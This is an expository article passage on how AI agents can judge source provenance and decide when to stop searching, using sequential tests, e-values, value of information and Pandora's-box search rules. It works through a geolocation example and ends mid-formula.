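Agents can avoid this error, as several strong and inexpensive models do, so *LaunderBench* also examines which part of a system should judge provenance and how it should pass the result on. If one agent searches and passes on only "three sources agree", the agent writing the conclusion can't tell that the sources share an origin.

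Real investigations can be harder than this, because many copies cite no source. A language model can also reword a claim so thoroughly that comparing the texts won't reveal the copying. Asking another AI model to confirm the claim may not help, since both models may have learned it from the same pages.

An agent would be safer assuming that a page with no traceable source is probably a copy. If the chance of copying is 90%, and *h* and *f* are again 0.8 and 0.2, each such page has a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. Ten of them would not quite double the odds. The same ten pages would multiply the odds by more than a million if the agent treated them as independent.

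There is not yet a good way to measure how agents handle the whole task. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking what agents do and which evidence they use, found no benchmark that covers the complete provenance chain. Existing systems often record which sources and tools an agent used, but few connect those records to the individual claims they support. Palmieri and colleagues write that researchers have tested open-source intelligence agents only in conditions where nobody is trying to deceive them. Someone who wanted to blame force X for the strike could easily post the same clip from 50 accounts.

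A harness can reduce the risk by having the agent record the earliest known origin of each item, group items that share one, and update its confidence once per group. For the depot clip, the agent that searched would pass on "three posts, one origin, likelihood ratio 4", with links to all three.

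## Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An agent that multiplies likelihood ratios keeps a running measure of how strong its evidence is, and it needs to know how high that measure must be before it can stop. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the Second World War. Their best-known stopping rule limits how often an investigator will be wrong over many cases, while the Bayesian alternative is based on how probable the claim at hand is. The two rules can give different answers for the same evidence, as they do for the location of the depot video.

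### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The problem came from the US Navy. According to QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, the standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fire a fixed number of pairs, such as 1,000, and count how often each design won. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was clearly better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published his solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

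Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the running product of the likelihood ratios, which starts at 1. After each observation, the investigator compares the product with two thresholds, A and B:

- If the product is A or more, stop and accept the claim.
- If the product is B or less, stop and reject the claim.
- If the product is between A and B, collect another observation.

The investigator sets the thresholds by choosing two error rates in advance. The probability of accepting the claim if it is false is α, and the probability of rejecting it if it is true is β. Wald's thresholds are:

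A = (1 − β) / α

B = β / (1 − α)

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, A is 18 and B is about 0.105.

To see why the thresholds limit the error rates, take any series of findings that leads the investigator to accept the claim. Its likelihood ratio is at least A, so the series is at least A times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Adding up all such series gives:

P(accept if true) ≥ A × P(accept if false)

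The left side can't be more than 1, so the probability of accepting a false claim can't be more than 1/A. With A = 18, that is about 5.6%. By the same argument, the probability of rejecting a true claim is at most B, or 10.5%.

Both limits are slightly above the targets of 5% and 10%. Wald's formulas assume that the product lands exactly on a threshold, but it usually overshoots. One of the error rates can therefore exceed its target, although their sum can't exceed α + β (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). An investigator who needs to guarantee both targets can use 1/α and β as the thresholds, which here are 20 and 0.10.

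Overshoot often makes the test stricter than planned. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 tests with the same targets and got error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%. The observations were so informative that a test needed only 1.6 of them on average, and a single strong observation can carry the product far past a threshold. An agent that relies on a few strong pieces of evidence can overshoot in the same way.

A problem in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, illustrates how much evidence the test can save. Each observation either doubles the odds of a claim or halves them. Doubling happens two thirds of the time if the claim is true and one third of the time if it is false. An investigator who fixes the number of observations in advance needs 23 to keep both error rates at 5% or less. Wald's thresholds for those rates are 19 and 1/19, but the product of the doublings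 and halvings is always a power of two, so the test stops at 32 or 1/32. Both error rates are then about 3%, and the test takes about 14 observations on average, though an unlucky run can take more than 23.

In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whether the claim is true or false. The MIT notes call the result "unexpectedly strong", because one might expect a test to save time on true claims by spending longer on false ones. But the proof assumes the observations are independent and all of the same kind. An agent's searches differ in the resources they use and in how much they can reveal, so Wald's test may not be the quickest for an agent.

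### Stopping at a posterior probability

Suppose an agent gives the depot a prior probability of 0.20 as the location of the video and then finds four pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Running product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The storage tanks match a satellite image | 8 | 8 | 0.667 |
| A fence in an old photo of the depot is missing from the video | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 |
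| The hills on the horizon match a terrain map | 6 | 24 | 0.857 |
| The same account posted other clips from nearby streets that week | 4 | 96 | 0.960 |

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, Wald's test stops at the third item, because 24 is above 18. At that point, the probability that the camera was at the depot is only 0.857. The agent meets the 0.95 standard of proof, which came from the costs of the two possible errors, only with the fourth item. (The standard applies here to the location alone. The full claim also depends on the other links.)

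The results differ because α is the share of false claims that the test accepts, not the share of accepted claims that are false. If an agent checks 1,000 possible locations, each with a prior of 0.20, about 200 will be right and 800 wrong. With error rates of exactly 5% and 10%, it will accept about 40 of the wrong locations and 180 of the right ones, so about 18% of the accepted locations will be wrong. If 500 of the locations had been right, the figure would have been about 5%.

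The Bayesian rule avoids this problem by having the agent stop when the posterior (the probability after the evidence) reaches the standard of proof or falls to the level at which the agent reports the claim as refuted. This is the same as Wald's test with thresholds that depend on the prior, so an unlikely claim takes more evidence to accept than a likely one, and less to reject. For the depot, the upper threshold is the combined ratio of 76 from earlier, and the lower one is about 0.21. To set an equally strict upper threshold in Wald's test, the agent would need an α of about 0.012.

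The posterior is the better guide for an agent that reports on individual claims, because a reader wants to know how likely each claim is to be true. But it needs a prior, and a prior that is too high will make the agent stop too early. Wald's thresholds don't need a prior, and they suit jobs such as screening a stream of similar posts, where the aim is to limit the share of false posts that get through.

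Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply the Bayesian rule to language models in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*. They consider a system that puts a question with two possible answers to several models, one query at a time. It updates the probability after each reply and stops when the chance of error is low enough. They calculate that when each reply carries little information, the best plan with a fixed number of queries costs four times as much as the best sequential plan. They also find that when the system must be very reliable, it rarely needs more than two models, one that confirms the first answer efficiently and one that does so for the second.

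### The dispute over optional stopping

Looking at the results so far to decide whether to collect more is called optional stopping. Many researchers learn to regard it as cheating. Suppose a researcher compares two treatments that work equally well. She will declare a difference if her data would be surprising in a world without one, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. This is correct if she tests once, at the end. If she tests repeatedly as patients come in and stops at the first significant result, false alarms become much more common, as *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* shows:

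| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Each test is another opportunity for a chance result to look like a real effect. The researcher never discovers a false alarm, because she stops collecting data when it happens. Five tests on separate sets of patients would have a 23% chance of a false alarm. The figure here is lower because each test includes the data from earlier tests, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains.

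An agent that searches until it has enough support seems to be doing the same thing. Many Bayesians reply that a posterior doesn't depend on why the investigator stopped. The probability of getting certain findings and then stopping is the probability of the findings times the probability of stopping after seeing them. If the decision to stop depends only on the findings, the second probability is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. The product of 96 for the depot is equally strong evidence whether the agent planned to collect four items or stopped at four because it was satisfied.

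*Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this idea, the stopping rule principle, to Barnard's work in the late 1940s. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) argues that researchers who report a Bayes factor do no harm by hiding their optional stopping. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that averages over the forms a hypothesis can take, such as different sizes of a treatment effect.

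More worryingly, with unlimited tests the researcher is certain to get a significant result eventually, so she could decide on her conclusion before she starts. By contrast, the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1996 that, under the usual rules of probability, a Bayesian can't design an experiment that is certain to raise the probability of a hypothesis.

This is because an agent's possible posteriors must average out to its prior. If the location starts at 0.20, the agent can't be certain of reaching 0.95, because the average would then be at least 0.95. Its chance of reaching 0.95 is at most 0.20/0.95, or about 21%, however long it searches. If the camera was somewhere else, the chance is at most 1/76, or about 1.3%. The result can fail for "improper" priors, which don't add up to 1 but which statisticians sometimes use for convenience.

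All this assumes that the agent's prior and likelihoods are right. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) examine what happens when they are wrong. The paper first repeats a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who generated data from two hypotheses and stopped each run when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The final odds were accurate. Among runs that ended with odds of about 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was right about ten times as often as the other.

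But Rouder had drawn the size of the effect from the same prior that he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald instead chose particular, plausible effect sizes. The odds stayed reasonably accurate with a fixed number of observations, but not with optional stopping. This matters because many researchers use standard priors that they don't believe. Under one popular prior for a coin's bias, the coin is about ten times as likely to land the same way almost every time as to be almost exactly fair. When de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who used this prior whether they would bet accordingly, most said no.

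An agent's priors and likelihood ratios are usually rough estimates. The agent can ignore its stopping rule when it calculates the posterior, but it should expect errors in those estimates to affect the posterior more if it used the evidence gathered so far to decide when to stop.

### E-values

Statisticians have also developed the e-value, a measure of evidence that limits false alarms no matter when the investigator stops. An e-value is never negative, and it would be 1 or less on average if the claim were false. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) explains it as a $1 bet that pays out the e-value in dollars. If the claim is false, nobody can expect to make money from such bets, so a large payout is evidence that the claim is true.

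A likelihood ratio is an e-value when the investigator knows exactly how probable each finding would be if the claim were false. In the earlier example, an account reports 80% of true rumours and 20% of false ones, so its report has a ratio of 4 and its silence has a ratio of 0.25. If the rumour is false, the average ratio is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

After one bet, the investigator can put all the winnings into the next, which multiplies the e-values. The decision to bet again can depend on the results so far. If the claim is false, this doesn't raise the expected winnings, just as choosing when to leave a casino doesn't make its games profitable. By Ville's inequality, the product of the e-values for a false claim has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if the investigator checks after every observation and can continue indefinitely.

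*Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) compares the two approaches in a simulation using pairs of data streams with no real difference between them. The simulation tested for a difference after each new pair of observations, up to 1,000 times. The false alarm rate of the standard Fisher's exact test rose quickly, while the rate for e-values stayed within its limit.

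E-values also let an investigator collect more data after a disappointing result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a scientist who runs a standard test for a biased coin and finds nothing significant. She may realise that the bias is smaller than she expected, but she can't simply toss the coin some more, because the test has used up its whole allowance for false alarms. An investigator using e-values also doesn't have to be the one who decides when to stop. According to *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020), the limit on false alarms still holds if the money runs out or someone else ends the study, as long as that decision doesn't depend on future data. A harness can therefore cut off an agent at a step limit without making false acceptances more likely.

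Because of this flexibility, an e-value usually gives weaker evidence than a standard test on the same data if the investigator tests only once. E-values also don't take the prior into account. For the depot, the product of 24 after three items is above 20, so an e-value test with a 5% limit would accept the location at a probability of 0.857, just as Wald's test does. To reach a 95% probability, an agent still has to start from a prior and wait for a product of 76.

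### Do the assumptions hold on the web?

These rules all depend on likelihood ratios, which an agent rarely knows. Li and colleagues treat each model's accuracy as known because a company can measure it on past cases. They say their approach doesn't cover open-ended answers. An agent might have similar records for an account that has reported many strikes, but nobody has counted how often the hills in a video match the wrong place.

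Small errors in a ratio can change the decision. If the ratio for the hills is 4 rather than 6, the final probability for the depot is 0.94 instead of 0.96, and the agent should not have stopped. Errors that affect every item are much worse. In the MIT example, where each observation doubles or halves the odds, false claims are assumed to produce a favourable observation one third of the time. If the true figure is 45%, the test accepts about 27% of false claims instead of 3%. Raising the upper threshold from 32 to 1,024, and lowering the other to match, should cut false acceptances to 0.1%, but with the true figure at 45% it would cut them only to 12%. If false claims produce favourable observations more than half the time, as they might when many people are spreading a rumour, raising the thresholds increases the error rate.

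As a precaution, the agent can give each ratio a range and stop only if the low end meets the standard. Suppose the agent thinks an account reports between 20% and 40% of false rumours. If it assumes 40%, a report from that account has a ratio of 2, compared with 4 at 20%. The ratio of 2 is still a valid e-value if the true figure is below 40%, because the average ratio for a false rumour is then below 1. The agent will need more evidence, but it won't accept more false claims than it planned to.

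The limit on false acceptances holds even if the items of evidence are not independent, although Wald and Wolfowitz needed independence to prove that the test is the quickest. Fischer and Ramdas point out that the limit only requires each new factor to average 1 or less if the claim is false, given everything the investigator has already seen. To meet this condition, an agent has to work out each ratio in light of the earlier items, as with accounts that may have copied each other. Multiplying the ratios as if every item were new breaks the condition.

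The agent also must not select evidence because it supports the claim. It can use earlier results to choose its next search, provided it counts whatever the search returns. For example, suppose an agent compares ten landmarks in the video with the depot, and each has an 80% chance of matching if the location is right and a 20% chance if it is wrong. At a wrong location, about two will match by luck. If the agent counts only those two, the product is 16, and the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.80. If it also counts the eight mismatches, the product is about 0.0002, and the location is almost certainly wrong.

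Selection can also happen before the agent sees any results. A search for "depot strike 3 May" will mostly return pages that repeat the claim, whether it is true or not, so those pages have a ratio close to 1 even if they all agree. A harness can log every query and result, which exposes any misses the agent left out. The agent still has to consider what each search would have returned if the claim were false.

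Finally, an agent following these rules compares only the hypotheses it has already listed, so a missing explanation can make it too sure, as with the factory that had moved across town. If a second depot next door, built to the same plan, fitted all four findings as well as the first and warranted a prior of 0.02, the probability of the first depot would be about 0.88 rather than 0.96, and the agent should not have stopped. It is therefore worth trying once more to think of an alternative just before stopping.

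### Repeated answers from one model

An agent can also gather "evidence" by asking a language model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. This technique, called self-consistency, often improves accuracy. Because each answer costs money, researchers have adapted sequential tests to decide how many to collect.

Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, estimate the posterior probability that the answer leading so far is the one the model gives most often, and stop when that probability is high enough. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives its usual one 80% of the time, the method can stop with 95% confidence once one answer is three ahead of the other. For questions with more possible answers, it tracks the two most frequent and groups the rest together. The prior comes from how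 the model's answers were spread on earlier questions.

The researchers tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, using recorded answers from three older models. For Qwen-2.5-72B, with a 99% threshold, their method took about six answers per question and an earlier method took about eight:

| | Found the model's most common answer | Found the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
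| New method | 99.5% | 88.1% |
| Earlier method | 100% | 87.6% |

Both methods almost always found the model's usual answer, but across the three models that answer was correct in only 87.6% of cases. Collecting more answers could not fix this. One of the two most common answers was correct in 93.3% of cases, and stopping early occasionally helped by picking the second most common answer when it was the right one. Huang and colleagues leave open how to handle questions where the model's usual answer is wrong.

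*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to check whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common one, which it describes as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness". The method doesn't need a list of possible answers. If an answer has not appeared in 100 tries, for instance, the method can treat its probability as no more than about 6.6%, with a 5% limit on false certification overall. This works because each try is a random draw from the same model. An agent can't use its number of web searches to set a similar limit on an explanation it hasn't thought of, because searches are not random draws from the possible explanations of a video.

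For the depot, an agent might ask a vision model 20 times whether the video matches the satellite image and get 19 yeses. This is good evidence that the model tends to say yes to this question, but the agent needs the model's record on other videos to know how strongly that supports the match. If the model answers mostly yes for 90% of correct matches and 30% of wrong ones, a mostly-yes result has a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio is still 3 after 500 yeses, because the repeated answers share the same training and the same mistakes. If the agent treated just four of them as independent, it would get a combined ratio of 81, enough to raise the probability of the location from 0.20 past the 0.95 standard without any other evidence.

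## Stopping when the next search is not worth its cost

The rules so far cover when an agent's evidence is strong enough, but they ignore the resources that searching takes. After three pieces of evidence, the probability that the camera was at the depot was 0.857, below the 0.95 standard. Whether the agent should search again depends on how many resources the next search would take and how likely it is to change what the agent reports.

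### The value of information

The value of information is how much one more piece of evidence is expected to improve a decision, before subtracting the cost of getting it. The decision theorist Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* retells his example of a construction company bidding for a government contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The most the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest competing bid is the profit it expects with the spy's report minus the profit it expects without it.

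The same reasoning applies to the depot, where publishing a false location carries a loss of 19 and withholding a true one carries a loss of 1. If the agent stops now, its expected loss is 0.143 × 19 = 2.714 if it publishes and 0.857 × 1 = 0.857 if it withholds, so it would withhold.

Suppose the agent could also compare the road markings in the video with street-level photographs. This check comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the location is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. The expected losses then split up as follows:

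| Result of the check | Expected loss from publishing | Expected loss from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.543 | 0.686 |
| Negative | 2.171 | 0.171 |
| Total | 2.714 | 0.857 |

Each figure already includes the chance of that result. For example, the chance that the location is right and the check is positive is 0.857 × 0.8 = 0.686, and withholding would then mean a loss of 1.

A positive result raises the probability that the claim is true to 0.96, and a negative one lowers it to 0.60. An agent that runs the check can publish after a positive result and withhold after a negative one. Its expected loss is then 0.543 from publishing plus 0.171 from withholding, or 0.714 in total. Without the check, the expected loss is 0.857, so the check is worth up to 0.143.

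An informative check is worth nothing if no result would change what the agent does. If the road markings came out positive 60% of the time at the right location and 30% of the time at a wrong one, a positive result would raise the probability only to 0.923, so the agent would withhold its answer either way. Knowing the truth for certain would remove the entire expected loss of 0.857, so no amount of further searching can be worth more than that.

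### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, where utility measures how good an outcome is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer to act on a probability that is correct given more evidence over one that is correct given less.

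The table above shows how the proof works. An agent that decides now has to choose one column, while an agent that looks first can choose the better cell in each row. Picking the best cell row by row can't turn out worse than picking the best single column. If *g*(*k*, *j*) is what action *j* contributes to expected utility when the result is *k*, then:

Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*)

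The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every possible result. Others made similar arguments before Good, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that one assumption of the proof is that looking does not change the facts that matter. He illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is dry. An agent could make a similar mistake by asking an uploader where they filmed a clip, if the question prompts them to delete their account.

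The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. AI agents can easily break this condition. Suppose a free search finds a repost of the video. The repost is equally likely to exist wherever the camera was, so its likelihood ratio should be 1, but the agent gives it 4. The agent now believes the probability is 0.96 and publishes. The true probability is still 0.857, so the expected loss is 2.714, up from 0.857 without the search.

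Good's result also depends on a particular theory of rational choice. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents. This matters for an agent that uses ranges for its likelihood ratios as a precaution. Schwarz goes further in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calling the general conclusion "clearly false". But if an agent has definite probabilities and reads its results correctly, the usual reason to stop is that searching takes time or other resources.

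### Choosing among sources

An agent can usually choose between several searches that differ in how much effort they take and how useful they are likely to be. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, using closed boxes that each contain an unknown prize. The searcher knows the odds for each box, pays a fee to open it, and can stop at any time, but keeps only the best prize she has found.

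Weitzman's solution gives each box a reservation value. This is the size of prize that, if the searcher already had it, would make her indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. For a box with fee *c* and prize *x*, the reservation value *z* satisfies:

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds *z*, counting zero when it doesn't. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when her best prize so far is larger than the reservation value of every closed box.

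*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a simplified version of Weitzman's example. Box A costs 15 to open and contains 55 or 100 with equal probability. Box B costs 20 and contains 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. A searcher who could open only one box should choose A, which would earn her 62.5 on average after the fee, compared with 28 for B.

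But B has the higher reservation value, *z*. For A, 0.5 × (100 − *z*) = 15, so *z* is 70. For B, 0.2 × (240 − *z*) = 20, so *z* is 140. Opening B first earns 78 on average, compared with 75 for opening A first, because the searcher can skip A's fee if she finds the 240.

The rule therefore favours long shots that could end the search early. For the depot video, one such find would be a reliably dated copy from before 3 May. When every box might contain the same object, the rule becomes simpler still: look first where the chance of success per dollar is highest. If finding an earlier copy is worth $15, the agent's options might be:

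| Where to look | Cost | Chance of success | Chance per dollar | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse image search | $1 | 20% | 20% | $10 |
| Archives of local channels | $3 | 30% | 10% | $5 |
| Paid local researcher | $10 | 50% | 5% | −$5 |

The agent should try the image search, then the archives, and then stop. The researcher is the most likely to find a copy, but costs $10, and a 50% chance of $15 is worth only $7.50.

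This calculation treats the three chances as independent. But each search that finds nothing makes it less likely that an earlier copy exists, which lowers the chances for the remaining places. Weitzman's rule requires independence. He expected that opening a box early would often be better if its contents reveal something about the others, but he saw no simple rule for such cases. For instance, an agent might begin with the history of an account that posted six of the clips it is checking. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, later work on one version with correlated boxes found that even roughly approximating the best policy can require exponentially many samples of past data.

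A more basic mismatch is that Weitzman's searcher keeps only one prize, whereas an agent keeps all its evidence. Two clues that are each too weak to justify publication may be enough together, so the value of a clue depends on what the agent already has.

The rule can also fail when the number of searches is limited. If the searcher has time to open only one box, she should choose A, even though she should start with B when she can open both. Similarly, an agent that has used 29 of its 30 tool calls should not use the last one on a search that is unlikely to succeed and is worth trying only because success would make later searches unnecessary.

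In Weitzman's model, the searcher must open a box before taking it, but an agent can report a claim it hasn't checked. Doval (2014), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows how this option changes the best search order, using the example of a student choosing between two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and each visit reduces his payoff by 0.25. Under Weitzman's rule, he should visit A first. If he can enrol without visiting, he should visit B first and, if it is worth 0, enrol at A unseen. Similarly, an agent with a favourite explanation might do better to investigate the main rival first and, if the rival fails, accept the favourite without another check.

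Weitzman's model can be extended to fit some features of web searches. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a version in which the searcher opens each box in stages, paying at each stage to learn more about the prize. A version of Weitzman's rule is still optimal as long as she must complete every stage before taking the prize. An agent does something similar when it reads a search snippet, opens the page and then pays for a translation.

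### Looking more than one step ahead

The calculation for the road markings used one-step look-ahead, which assumes that the agent will decide immediately after the check. This can make a search seem worthless when that search would make a later one useful.

When the agent had matched only the storage tanks, the probability was 0.667, or odds of 2. Suppose it can run up to two independent checks from that point, each with the same 0.8 and 0.2 chances as before and a cost of 0.05. One positive result would raise the odds to 8, still below the 19 needed to publish. The first check can't change the decision, so one-step look-ahead gives it a value of zero, and the agent stops.

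Two positive results would raise the odds to 32, which is enough for the agent to publish. If it runs the second check only after a positive first result, the expected loss from errors falls from 0.667 to 0.493. The agent will need 1.6 checks on average, which adds 0.08 to the loss. The total of 0.573 is still below 0.667, so it should keep searching.

Dynamic programming finds such plans by starting at the last possible check and working backwards. If *S*(*p*) is the expected loss from stopping at probability *p*, and *c* is the cost of another check, the lowest achievable loss with *n* checks left is:

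*V*ₙ(*p*) = min{ *S*(*p*), *c* + E[*V*ₙ₋₁(*p*′)] }

Here *p*′ is the probability after the next result, and *V*₀(*p*) is *S*(*p*). The second term includes the option to stop or continue at every later stage, which one-step look-ahead leaves out.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies this method to a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one. As the small model writes its answer, the system updates the probability *b* that the answer will be right. Each remaining step costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong answer costs *L*. The stronger model is right with probability *q*. A short-sighted rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and hands over at step *t* of *T* if:

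*b* < *q* − γ/*L* + (*T* − *t*)κ/*L*

This is close to one-step look-ahead and has a similar flaw. It treats the choice as final, although the small model could write a little more and hand over later if things go badly.

In Shaikh's simulation, an answer takes 40 steps. The penalty is 0.002 for each step, 0.15 for handing over to the stronger model, and 1 for an error. The stronger model is right 90% of the time, so the threshold at the first step is 0.9 − 0.15 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828. The small model starts at only 0.60, so the short-sighted rule hands over 62% of tasks after one step.

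The dynamic program sets the early threshold at about 0.02, because there is almost nothing to lose by taking another step, which may show that the small model is doing fine. The threshold rises slowly to 0.08, then jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when waiting can't provide any more information.

| Rule | Accuracy | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Always hand over | 90.1% | 0.150 |
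| Short-sighted rule | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| One fixed threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Dynamic program | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The last three rows beat the stronger model only because the simulation makes that model equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. Comparing the rules is more informative. Full look-ahead clearly beats the short-sighted rule but only slightly beats a single well-chosen threshold.

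The short-sighted rule does not always stop much too soon. When Shaikh raised the cost of a step tenfold, even the dynamic program handed over almost immediately in the first half of the answer. Looking ahead is most useful when the next step has a low cost and its results could change the plan.

Shaikh also tested the approach on 257 programming tasks with two older open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B and 7B. Switching from the smaller model to the larger one partway through a task gave about 75% accuracy and used 30% fewer generated tokens than waiting for the smaller model to finish. This test used a fixed threshold, so nobody yet knows how much the dynamic program would add with real models.

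### How people decide to stop

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely optimise like this. Instead they "satisfice", which means they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that level. This can be a good strategy. If all of Weitzman's boxes are identical, a searcher following his rule also accepts the first prize above a fixed level. Weitzman derives that level from the odds and the fee, whereas a satisficer may just pick one that feels right.

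Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe investigated how people stop searching online in a 2007 experiment, which Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, describe and repeat. The original participants were 115 students, who each looked for a television, a job and a map of the Battle of Fallen Timbers, which they then had to draw from memory. There was no time limit. Afterwards, the students explained why they had stopped, and coders sorted the explanations into five rules:

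- **Mental list:** they had found everything on a list of requirements.
- **Single criterion:** they had found the one thing they cared about.
- **Magnitude threshold:** they felt they had enough information.
- **Difference threshold:** new results no longer added anything.
- **Representational stability:** their overall picture had stopped changing.

Gerhart and Windsor repeated the experiment online with 124 students, updated the shopping and job tasks, and asked for a description of the battlefield instead of a drawing. The results were similar. Each cell gives the share of students in 2007, then in 2017:

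| Rule | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | 55%, 54% | 55%, 50% | 12%, 6% |
| Single criterion | 16%, 24% | 12%, 17% | 3%, 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | 13%, 9% | 7%, 17% | 49%, 57% |
| Difference threshold | 0%, 6% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 11% |
| Representational stability | 9%, 7% | 3%, 6% | 20%, 19% |
| Other | 8%, 0% | 23%, 8% | 10%, 2% |

To decide when to stop, students mostly used a list when they knew what they needed, and a sense of having enough when the task was unfamiliar. The evidence for the exact shares is fairly weak, because the coders in 2017 initially agreed only moderately (0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and students may not know why they stopped. Neither experiment tested whether the students stopped at a good time.

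Verification often resembles the map task, and an agent that stops when it feels it has enough is not accounting for how harmful an error would be. If it has written down its links and rival explanations, it can work from that list instead, but it still has to judge whether the evidence for each is strong enough.

Stopping when results become repetitive is riskier, because ten copies of one post would satisfy this rule without settling the claim. Gerhart and Windsor suggest that more people may have used the rule in 2017 because websites increasingly repeated one another. In *How far will you go?*, Wu (2014) varied the number and position of relevant results on the first page of a search and found that when people stopped depended on how relevant that page looked.

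### Can an agent estimate the value of a search?

To decide whether a search is worth it, someone has to compare the harm from the two errors with the cost of searching, as well as with each other. If withholding a true location does $100 worth of harm, the road-marking check is worth up to $14.30.

The probabilities are harder to get right, and small errors in them can greatly change a check's value. The check was worth 0.143 with a 20% chance that a wrong location would pass it. If the true chance is 30%, a positive result raises the probability only to 0.94, and the check is worth nothing. If the chance is 10%, the check is worth 0.41.

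An agent can learn some of the probabilities from experience. A harness could record what each type of search cost, what it found and whether the result changed the verdict. Beyhaghi and Cai report that, for independent boxes, the number of past samples needed to get close to the best policy grows roughly in proportion to the number of boxes. Halving the allowed gap from the best policy takes about four times as many samples. But an agent investigating a strike may have few comparable cases with known answers.

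The agent's current probability can be wrong too. Shaikh argues that improving this estimate helps more than refining the stopping rule. Shaikh proves that, at the short-sighted threshold, the extra loss from deciding on a wrong probability is at most *L* times its average error. The worst cases are tasks that seem to be going well but will fail. When 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over fewer tasks, because it appeared to need less help.

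In the test with real models, the estimate was barely better than chance at first (AUROC 0.51) and improved to 0.76 by the end of the answer. It was therefore least reliable when stopping would have saved the most. The programming tasks also came with tests that showed which answers were right, so Shaikh could learn the estimate from clear outcomes.

Rough estimates are often good enough when searches are cheap. Suppose a search costs five cents and its value is 0.143 times the harm of withholding a true finding. The search is worth running if that harm exceeds 35 cents, or $3.50 if the agent has overestimated the search's value tenfold. For ordinary web searches, the agent can therefore focus on whether a result could change its report, alone or together with later results. It needs better estimates before it buys a satellite image for hundreds of dollars or asks a human investigator to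 spend a day on the case.

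## Drawing a conclusion when a search finds nothing

When a search finds nothing, the agent has to judge whether the thing it was looking for doesn't exist or the search missed it. That judgment depends on the detection probability, the chance that the search would find the thing if it existed.

### When absence of evidence counts

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that failing to find evidence for a claim is evidence against it whenever three conditions hold. The investigator must not already be certain about the claim, the evidence must be more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false, and the investigator must take everything else they know into account. This contradicts the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used in 2002 about the failure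 to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

His example is a cabin in the snow. The absence of bear tracks outside is evidence that no bear has visited, but it is worthless if a friend staying there likes to cover up tracks, or if nobody went out to look.

Let *p* be the probability that the thing exists and *d* the detection probability. If the thing doesn't exist, the search will certainly find nothing (ignoring false finds). If it does exist, the search will find nothing with probability 1 − *d*. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 1 − *d*, and the new probability is:

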